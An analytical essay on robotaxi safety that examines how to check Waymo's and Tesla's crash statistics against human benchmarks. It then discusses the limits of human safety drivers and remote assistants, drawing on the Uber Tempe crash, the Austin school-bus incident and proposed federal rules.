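Britain separates approval of the vehicle from permission to run the service. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, national government authorises vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the whole Act in operation from the second half of 2027. It introduced permits for passenger services first. Transport for London (TfL) could use its power of consent to ask for selected parts of an operator's safety case, starting with how the cars handle roadworks on the streets where they would run.

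## Reading the crash record

Once the cars are on the road, crash statistics can test a safety case's prediction that the service will be safe. Waymo reports on its Safety Impact page that, by the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the vehicle. It calculates that the cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 82% fewer causing any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

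Checking a claim like this takes five steps: count comparable crashes, find the miles driven, build a human benchmark for the same roads, correct for crashes that people don't report, and work out the uncertainty. A mistake at any step can make robotaxis look much safer or much more dangerous than they are.

### Counting comparable crashes

Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). But its cars drove about 5 million driverless miles there in 2024 and, going by Waymo's running totals, about 33 million in 2025. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from roughly 14 to 7. Part of that fall may be because, in June 2025, federal regulators stopped requiring reports of the slightest contacts.

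Most of the crashes are minor. More than 80% of those in the county in 2026 caused no apparent injury, and the Waymo was stationary in 82 of the 186 reported by early October. People seldom report minor crashes to the police, so comparing all reported robotaxi crashes with police-reported crashes of human-driven cars is biased against the robotaxis.

Jacobs makes this mistake in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*. Jacobs compares nine Tesla crashes in about 500,000 miles, or one every 55,000, with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers. One of the nine Teslas hit an animal, and another hit a stationary object in a car park. The Teslas also had safety monitors on board, so the figures don't describe driverless operation.

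The article's human figure seems to be in the wrong unit, too. Americans have about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, or one every 530,000 miles. But most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the average vehicle is in a crash about once every 300,000 miles. This per-vehicle figure is the right comparison for a fleet's crashes per mile.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a more careful study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They examined the crash reports that all operators of Level 4 vehicles filed with the federal government from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. The researchers then discarded about a quarter of these because the automation was off, the incident happened off the public road, or there was no real crash, as when a parking gate's arm came down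 on a car.

For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes or maybe for only 159, or 22%. These judgements are subjective, but police involvement appeared in the reports for 68% of the "yes" cases and 16% of the "no" cases, which supports them.

Waymo mostly avoids such judgements by counting crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag. These are easier to identify in both sets of data, but there are fewer of them.

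### Finding the miles

No federal rule requires American operators to publish their mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, along with files that let outsiders repeat its calculations. The IIHS researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, but could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. IIHS complains that nobody can know how often the other companies' vehicles crash, and its researchers want the government to require operators to report mileage by month and place, and to separate driverless miles from supervised ones.

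Researchers can compare the mix of crashes even without mileage. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to sort the federal reports from all operators by crash type, and compared 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share of the driverless crashes. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars struck the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them from behind.

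These figures show the mix of robotaxi crash types, not how often robotaxis crash. A fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

Jang also found a problem with the companies' written descriptions. In 26 crashes, the coded point of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the language model, working from the descriptions, identified only 7 of them. Jang therefore used the coded data for the rear-end result, and others who study these reports should do the same.

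### Building a benchmark for the same roads

Waymo's human benchmark starts with police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Busy districts usually have more crashes per mile, so a taxi service that works mainly in the city centre is compared with a higher human crash rate.

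Teoh and colleagues used each whole urban area, again excluding freeways. The table shows injury crashes per million miles under both methods, and both human rates have the same correction for unreported crashes.

| City | Waymo's cars | Human drivers, Waymo's benchmark | Human drivers, from the IIHS data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 2.57 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.12 |
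| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.88 |

The benchmarks almost agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high as the IIHS's. The IIHS area includes Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense city during the study, so Waymo's benchmark is probably the closer match. But San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects of human drivers across all its cities, so using the IIHS figure there would lower the overall reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 71%.

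Neither benchmark adjusts for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night than human drivers do, the comparison makes them look somewhat worse than it should.

Waymo's cars are also newer than most. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re, with Waymo's participation, addressed this by comparing liability claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer equipment seems to explain little of the difference. However, Jang (2026) reports in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that Waymo had only two injury claims and nine property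 damage claims in that comparison.

Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of its 64 driverless crashes in the IIHS study, and an empty car has no occupants to injure. In Jang's comparison of crash types, empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap in how often crashes cause injury. That part of the reduction in injuries is a real benefit, but it doesn't come from better driving. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag deployed are also down 82%, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. This is good evidence that empty cars explain only part of its record.

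### Correcting for crashes that people don't report

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo therefore divides the injury crash rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half.

Its published results imply 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected of human drivers. Without the correction, the expected number would be about 696, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. In a deliberately harsh calculation that leaves out the correction and also uses the lower benchmark for San Francisco, the reduction would still be about 57%.

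Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags. If the police miss some of those crashes too, Waymo's advantage in those categories is larger than it reports.

The IIHS researchers dealt with the same problem by removing robotaxi crashes that a person would not have reported, instead of raising the human crash rate. Doing both would correct for the problem twice.

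### Working out the uncertainty

Waymo's headline figure for serious crashes comes from very few events. It reports a 94.8% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes. If human drivers would have had *H* such crashes, then

0.948 × *H* = 55, so *H* = 58

and Waymo had 58 − 55 = 3. The percentages for each city imply two in San Francisco, one in Phoenix and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta.

Three crashes could be a lucky result for a fleet with a higher underlying rate. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the average is *m*, the chance of three or fewer is

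e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2 + *m*³/6)

The chance of three or fewer crashes falls to 2.5% when *m* is about 8.8, which is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. The lower end is about 0.6, where the chance of three or more crashes is 2.5%. Dividing both by 58 gives 1% to 15% of the human rate, or a reduction of 85% to 99%, which is a strong result for so few crashes. For injuries of any severity, the same method gives a reduction of 79% to 85%.

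The interval accounts only for chance, not for a badly chosen benchmark or missing cases. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case "unknown" when it can't get the report in time. The count is only three, so a few unknown cases could matter.

Several crashes since June show how quickly such a small number can change. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a July crash in Los Angeles in which a car seriously injured a pedestrian and then hit a Waymo. The Machine Record also lists a head-on collision there in September, and its Atlanta entry says two people in a speeding car reported serious injuries in October. In Phoenix on 16 November, according to The Machine Record, which cites local stations and the police, a car hit a stopped Waymo and pushed it into another, and one person had life-threatening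 injuries. In all four cases another vehicle ran into the Waymo.

If the police class all four crashes as serious, the count will rise by five Waymos, because the Phoenix crash involved two. At its early 2026 pace, the fleet would have driven roughly 75 million more miles by then. The reduction would fall from 95% to about 89%, still within the interval.

The injury figure is steadier. It was also 82% at the end of 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, and the fleet has driven another 100 million miles since. If the injury rate had doubled in the first half of 2026, the cumulative reduction would have dropped to about 75%. A smaller increase might not be visible in the cumulative figure, so a regulator should also ask for separate figures for the latest six months.

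### How the independent study compares

Teoh and colleagues found 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. At the human rate, there would have been about 203, so the reduction is 68%, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

The results varied widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, where the benchmark included quieter places across the bay. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there in 555,000 miles. By the Poisson method, the true rate there could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

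Similarly, Waymo's rate of collisions with cyclists was 19% above the human rate in the IIHS study, but that was based on only three collisions. Over far more miles, Waymo now reports 9 cyclist injury crashes against 65 expected.

The study also found that drivers hit the back of a Waymo 40% less often per mile than the back of a human-driven car, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. This bears on the common complaint that robotaxis brake for no reason and other drivers run into them. Waymo's own figures show 48% fewer injuries from rear-end crashes than with human drivers, the smallest reduction among the common crash types. For crashes between vehicles at junctions, the reduction is 96%.

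Waymo's peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), also found the largest reduction in crashes at junctions. That fits Jang's finding that driverless cars have few crashes while turning across traffic. The agreement between methods is reassuring. But all three studies use the companies' own crash reports, and the two that calculate rates use Waymo's mileage, so the insurance claims are a more independent check.

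### Deaths and the rule of three

Deaths are so rare that a fleet can drive a long way without one by luck. If an event has a probability *p* on each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*). This drops to about 5% when *np* is 3, which gives the 95% limit of 3/*n* used earlier for closed lanes, known as the rule of three.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this reasoning to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles:

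3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet would need to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. The distance seemed enormous at the time, and Waymo has now almost covered it. But its cars have been involved in fatal crashes, so this calculation, which assumes no deaths, no longer applies.

Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* counts three such crashes up to late August 2026. In January 2025, a human driver in San Francisco ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, hit an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn right. The federal report that Platform Aeronaut reproduces also records this crash. In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV struck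 a man and threw him into the opposite lane, where he hit the side of a Waymo that had slowed to about 5 mph, according to Waymo's account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*.

The Dallas death happened after the June cut-off and outside the five cities in Waymo's comparison. The other two deaths are presumably among the three serious crashes in that comparison. With two deaths instead of none, the 3 in the rule becomes 6.3, and passing RAND's test would take about 580 million miles.

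A closer comparison uses IIHS data, in which human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles on city streets, or once every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have been involved in six by June. It was involved in two, and average human drivers driving the same distance would have two or fewer by chance about 6% of the time. The evidence points towards fewer deaths, but it isn't yet conclusive.

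Waymo's deaths could be counted as zero, since nobody has found it at fault in any of the three crashes, but then the human figure must also leave out drivers who weren't at fault. If half of those drivers weren't at fault, the expected number would drop from six to three, and a fleet no better than human drivers would still have a 5% chance of recording none.

### What Tesla's zero can show

TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* summarises Tesla's online Vehicle Safety Report. Between 22 January and 18 October 2026, Tesla's cars drove 3.11 million miles without a human driver, about two-thirds of them in Austin, and injured nobody. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance.

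By the rule of three, zero injury crashes is compatible with an average of up to three, at 95% confidence. That is about a third of the 9.1 expected of human drivers, so if Tesla's benchmark is sound, its cars have at least 67% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This doesn't show that Tesla is safer than Waymo, because a fleet with Waymo's injury rate would have a 12% chance of driving that far without an injury.

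Tesla had no serious-injury crashes in 3.11 million miles. Waymo's benchmark for Austin is 0.17 such crashes per million miles, so human drivers would have averaged about half a crash over the same distance and would have had none 59% of the time. Tesla's record is compatible with a serious-crash rate more than five times the human one. To show that it is no worse than human drivers in Austin, Tesla would need about 18 million miles without a serious crash.

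Tesla may be more than halfway to the 18 million miles. On 2 December it announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether these included supervised driving. Miles with a safety monitor on board can't count towards the total, because the monitor may have prevented crashes.

In early September Tesla's service ran only from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone*, so a human benchmark that covered the whole night would include dangerous hours when Tesla's cars were parked. Tesla also redacts most of the detail in its federal crash reports, so outsiders can't examine its crashes as they can Waymo's.

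### Harm that crash rates miss

Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where its cars have driven too few miles for a reliable result. Its 95% figure therefore doesn't cover the driving that led California to ban the cars from freeways in November.

It also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, and it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. An SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Understanding AI found this crash among 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026, most of which happened because another driver ran into the Waymo.

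The exclusion is reasonable because police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that made no contact. But a car that stops in a bad place can cause a crash without being hit. Regulators should count these cases separately.

The London Assembly had reason to doubt that safety figures from American cities would hold in London. More than 90% of the driverless miles in Jang's paper on insurance pricing came from three metropolitan areas. The paper estimates how much weight an insurer should give each city's own crash record, as opposed to the average for all the cities. That weight was only 12% to 46%, even in places where Waymo had driven for years, and a new city has no record to use.

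The crash rate leaves out harm that involves no collision, such as when a Waymo blocked emergency crews at the gas explosion in Dallas. It also leaves out near misses, such as the one with a toddler in a San Francisco crosswalk described in OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026). A city can keep its own log of delays to emergency vehicles and ask operators how often their cars brake hard for pedestrians.

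The hardest risk to see in advance is a single fault that affects many cars at once. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo's fleet drives about 200 million miles a year. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 43 serious crashes and Waymo about two. Suppose that once every five years a faulty update caused 50 serious crashes in one night. Waymo's reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers would be about 71% over the five years, but the published figure would still be 95% in the four years without a faulty update. The Poisson interval would not reflect this risk, because it assumes that crashes happen independently.

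Waymo has offered driverless rides to the public for about six years without such a night. If we count years instead of miles, we can conclude from the rule of three only that such nights happen less than once every two years on average.

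## Deciding what human supervisors can be relied on to do

Waymo's crash record measures its software and its remote staff together, so it can't show how much each contributes. An examiner needs to know this because a safety case often relies on a person to protect against the software's weaknesses.

Safety drivers and remote assistants fail in different ways. A safety driver has to notice the software's mistake herself and correct it within seconds, often after hours without a problem. A remote assistant usually has longer to think, but she learns of a problem only if the software sends her a question.

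### Why watching can be harder than driving

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the safety driver's difficulty, although it long predates the job and examines industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a person stood by in case of trouble. Bainbridge argued that designers who consider people unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to do the hardest tasks without the routine work that used to give her practice.

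Manual skill, especially fine timing, fades without use. A practised operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long spell of watching, the practised operator may perform like the beginner. She also needs more skill than usual because she takes over when something is already wrong, and she may not know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

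Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee that they pay attention either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

A safety driver sees more activity than someone watching a control panel, but the event she is waiting for is just as rare. Suppose the software needs correcting once every 5,000 miles and she covers 100 miles in a shift. She will wait 50 shifts, on average, for a mistake she may have two seconds to correct. If engineers halve the error rate, the average wait will double to 100 shifts.

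Even a few minutes may not be enough for someone who has never practised the task. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that the crew had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. The crash fits Bainbridge's argument closely, though a single case can't show how common such failures are.

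Her remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift, practice on a simulator, and automatic shutdown wherever stopping was simple and cheap. She thought failures that unfold within seconds required a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

### The fatal crash in Tempe

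On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at 45 mph in Tempe, Arizona, with one safety driver at the wheel. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The software detected her but kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other", and discarded her earlier positions each time. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it never predicted her path correctly. The timings below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

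| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The safety driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detects the woman |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would now have the woman in view |
| About 2 | Last chance to stop in time with full braking |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent, but holds back the brakes for one second |
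| About 1 | The safety driver looks up |
| 0.02 | She begins to steer |

An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond, but the safety driver had about one. The car was travelling at 45 mph, or 66 feet per second, so it covered roughly 330 feet in the five seconds or so that the safety driver was looking down.

The operator had been streaming a television show for the whole trip and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. But she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had rewarded her performance a few months earlier. The NTSB treated her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails. It cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system fails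 less often.

Uber had meanwhile made the test programme more dependent on her. Five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two people to one. Cameras recorded its safety drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. The one-second delay in Uber's software was partly meant to let the safety driver take control. If the software could no longer prevent a crash after that second, it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

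In Volvo's simulations, its standard braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they probably overstate the system's performance. Still, the car already had automatic braking, which was the fast response that Bainbridge had recommended.

Uber restored both the second person and Volvo's braking before it resumed testing in December 2018. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two, and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also cut its top test speed to 25 mph. A car's braking distance at 25 mph is less than a third of its braking distance at 45 mph.

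A city that relies on safety drivers, as London does, can ask for the same protections. A camera can show where a driver is looking but not whether she understands what she sees. An operator could test her understanding on a closed course by having the software make a mistake she doesn't expect and timing her response. Bangor University adds that a supervisor needs the confidence to challenge the machine and the authority to step in.

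### Whether skill fades

The Tempe crash was a failure of attention, and it doesn't show whether safety drivers also lose the ability to drive well. The most direct evidence that skill fades comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, looking especially for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

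Other explanations remain possible. Nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists changes in the mix of patients, seasonal variation and longer-term trends among the possibilities. Its search found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference well within chance. For inexperienced doctors,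 it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but the gain over the first phase almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each procedure.

Both results may be right. The Polish centres were using AI routinely during the second period, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it and were practising without it every day. If skill returns quickly with practice, an average over a hundred or more procedures could hide a brief drop in skill. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

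This evidence doesn't establish how much skill robotaxi safety drivers lose, but it justifies having them drive manually at regular intervals. This is inexpensive, and the company can record how well they drive when they start the job and every few months afterwards. London's first safety drivers learned to drive in ordinary cars, but Bainbridge worried more about the next generation of plant operators, who would never have run the plant by hand.

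### How a request for remote help works

When the software is uncertain, it sends a request with images or other sensor data. At Waymo, the request goes to an available assistant who is certified for that kind of question. At Zoox, the assistant can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and see what the software plans to do next.

A Motional car typically stops and proposes a plan, which the assistant can approve or replace. She might, for example, tell the car to make two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. The software checks the surroundings again before the car moves. If the problem persists, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone to it.

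A Waymo assistant then returns to the pool, and her next request may come from a different car. She lacks the feel for the situation that Bainbridge's operators built up before a shift. She may not know that the car has already waited a minute or that children were crossing just before the request.

A human assistant's answer can also have more influence than "advice" suggests. Assistants at May Mobility, which runs small driverless fleets, can approve manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour, although the software must validate them first.

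Remote assistants can help only when the software requests it. Waymo's assistants do not watch the cars continuously, and Tesla says its staff connect to a car only when its system assigns them a request. If the software mistakes a flooded road for a wet one, it will not request help, so even a good remote assistant would not learn of a mistake that a good safety driver might catch.

Remote staff can still help once a car has stopped. After the collision with the girl in Santa Monica, a Waymo assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

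### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The road has two lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance. A fourth vehicle drove past, and an assistant in Novi replied "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

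This happened a month after Waymo filed a recall over its cars' behaviour around school buses. The software had stopped the car safely and lawfully, and its question to the assistant was reasonable, but the answer led the car to pass illegally.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked why the car followed unsafe advice. Waymo says its software can refuse such advice, but here it did not. The office also asked whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. These questions are less important, because neither problem looks like the main explanation. The assistant was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff was not to blame. A delay of a fraction of a second would matter only if the signals had just changed, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove past.

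The wording of the question may have contributed. It asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so "No" could have meant that it was some other vehicle or that the signals were off. Asking whether a stop arm was visible would have been clearer. The NTSB has not published what the assistant saw, and its preliminary account gives no cause.

### How many errors a human check removes

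The simplest estimate multiplies the machine's errors by the share that people miss:

undetected errors = machine errors × share people miss

With remote assistance, many of the software's errors do not reach a person. Suppose the software makes 100 errors and people miss 10% of the errors they are asked about. If the software asks about all 100, 10 remain. If it asks about only 60, people miss 6 of those and the other 40 go unchecked, so 46 remain. Even perfect assistants could not reduce the total below 40. To improve on that, engineers would have to make the software err less often or recognise more of its own errors.

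The estimate also assumes that people catch the software's errors as reliably as they judge scenes in general. But glare, rain or a half-hidden sign can cause both people and the software to make mistakes. In the invented example below, people misjudge 10% of all scenes, and most of the software's errors occur in scenes that people also find hard.

| | Clear scenes | Confusing scenes | All scenes |
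|---|---|---|---|
| Number of scenes | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Share people misjudge | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Software errors | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Errors left after a human check | 0.5 | 27 | 27.5 |

The simple estimate was 10 remaining errors, but the real number is nearly three times that. If the software also refers only 60% of its errors in each kind of scene to a human, 56.5 errors remain, so the human check removes fewer than half.

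The Austin case shows that assistants can also introduce errors, which the formula leaves out. Suppose Waymo's cars stop correctly for 1,000 loading buses and send a question each time. If assistants wrongly answer "No" to 1% of those questions, and the cars follow the advice, the assistants will have caused 10 illegal passes that waiting would have prevented. A regulator should therefore ask how often assistants correct the software and how often they change a correct decision to a wrong one.

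### Staffing, training and defaults

The number of assistants needed depends on how many requests the cars send, as well as on how many cars there are. If each of the 3,000 cars Waymo had in February 2026 sent two requests an hour and each request took 30 seconds, they would create 50 hours of work every hour, and the 70 assistants on duty would be busy about 71% of the time. If each car sent four, the work would need 100 people and the queue would keep growing, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco blackout. Zoox tracks how busy its staff are and takes cars out of service if necessary, which is a sensible rule for any operator.

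The location of remote assistants gets more political attention. Waymo's chief safety officer disclosed at a Senate hearing in February that some of the company's assistants work in the Philippines, as reported in Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). About half of them do, and Waymo is the only one of the seven companies questioned by Senator Markey that has assistants abroad. Its overseas staff need a Philippine driving licence and training in local road rules, and they do not handle the most complex emergencies. Transmission from overseas adds a tenth of a second, which hardly matters when a question takes several seconds to answer.

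Connection delay matters much more if remote staff can move the car than if they only answer questions. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla limits its remote staff to 10 mph, and at that speed a car travels more than 4 feet in 300 milliseconds. Tesla did not disclose its delay. An operator abroad who only answers questions is probably a smaller risk than one nearby who steers over a bad connection.

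Working conditions vary widely. May Mobility's assistants take ten minutes off for every 75 they work. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, uses 12-hour shifts with breaks. Bainbridge's half-hour limit concerns watching for rare events, so it doesn't directly apply to people who answer a steady flow of questions. But the questions will change as the software improves. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote requests in 2022 and now account for about 6%. If the software learns to handle the routine cases, assistants will get fewer but harder questions, which is the situation Bainbridge described.

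Training should therefore concentrate on rare cases. Waymo trains staff with recordings of real events, and May Mobility turns sessions that its staff handled badly into simulations. An operator can also slip recorded scenes with known answers into the daily work and publish the error rate for each type of question. If staff judged 3,000 recorded scenes of loading buses without a wrong "No", the operator could conclude with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that the rate of this error is below about one in 1,000.

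The way a company judges its staff affects their answers too. Waymo measures correctness and handling time, and it suspends an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake until she has retrained. Removing someone who may repeat a mistake is reasonable, but assistants who expect to lose their certification may be slower to report errors that nobody else has noticed. Aurora promises not to retaliate against staff who report fatigue or safety concerns.

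A second opinion helps most when it is independent. If two assistants each wrongly clear 1% of loading buses and their mistakes are unrelated, both would be wrong about once in 10,000 cases. But if half of those mistakes come from images that would mislead anyone, a second person looking at the same image would catch only about half of the mistakes. The second person should get a different camera view or a later picture.

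The car's default behaviour could prevent more errors than either measure. Advice that makes the car more cautious can take effect at once, while advice to go ahead should need support from the car's own sensors or a second person. At a loading bus, the car would wait by default until the stop arms fold. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 1,000 buses would add a little over eight hours of delay across the fleet. The rule needs an exception for parked buses with their lights off, which could otherwise block the car and the traffic behind it all day.

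Somebody also needs the authority to stop the service when the same mistake keeps happening. After Tempe, Uber let any employee in its self-driving division request a halt to testing on safety grounds. According to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school-bus hours, and Waymo refused. Koopman points out that the company could have put safety drivers in the cars instead. If they stayed alert, those drivers could have handled both the buses the software failed to recognise and those it asked about. A permit could specify who may order a pause and how many violations would trigger one.

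### The call for federal rules

After the San Francisco blackout in December 2025, Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's robotics centre and once advised the federal road safety regulator, called for federal regulation of remote operations. She wanted companies to have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, the Cyprus Mail reported. She and Koopman also wanted operators to be required to get further permits once their fleets passed a certain size. Waymo said that week that it was adapting its procedures for confirmation requests, which dated from its early deployment, to its current scale. Its statement did not address federal rules.

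In February and March 2026, seven companies set out their positions in letters answering questions from Senator Ed Markey. Nuro, which develops self-driving software for other companies, supported "thoughtful, risk-based regulation" and offered to help develop standards. Waymo said it would work with Congress on a national framework. Aurora pointed to a 2023 industry code of practice on remote assistance, whose development it had led. Tesla promised to cooperate with regulators as far as it could while protecting its trade secrets. Zoox already has to meet federal training and reporting requirements as a condition of the exemption that lets it run its cars. No company endorsed a legal minimum for backup staff in its letter.

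Waymo's best argument that new rules are unnecessary is an independent audit from 2025, in which the certification company TÜV SÜD visited one of Waymo's remote assistance centres and confirmed that its policies and practices followed the industry code. The audit is useful evidence about procedures and training, but it doesn't show how often assistants give wrong answers, and the Austin mistake happened after it.

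Voluntary disclosure has been slow. When a Financial Times columnist sent basic questions to Waymo, Tesla and Aurora in 2025, only Waymo replied, and it would not say how many people it used, according to The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans*. Waymo gave the number, 70, after a senator asked. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced a bill that would set standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, limit transmission delays and require reporting.

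The bill's reporting rules may do more for safety than its rules on location. May Mobility refused to disclose how often its staff step in, partly because companies have no standard way to measure this and the numbers could mislead. That is a fair objection to comparing today's figures, but a federal definition would remove it and let regulators compare how many requests each fleet makes per 1,000 miles and how often its assistants answer wrongly.

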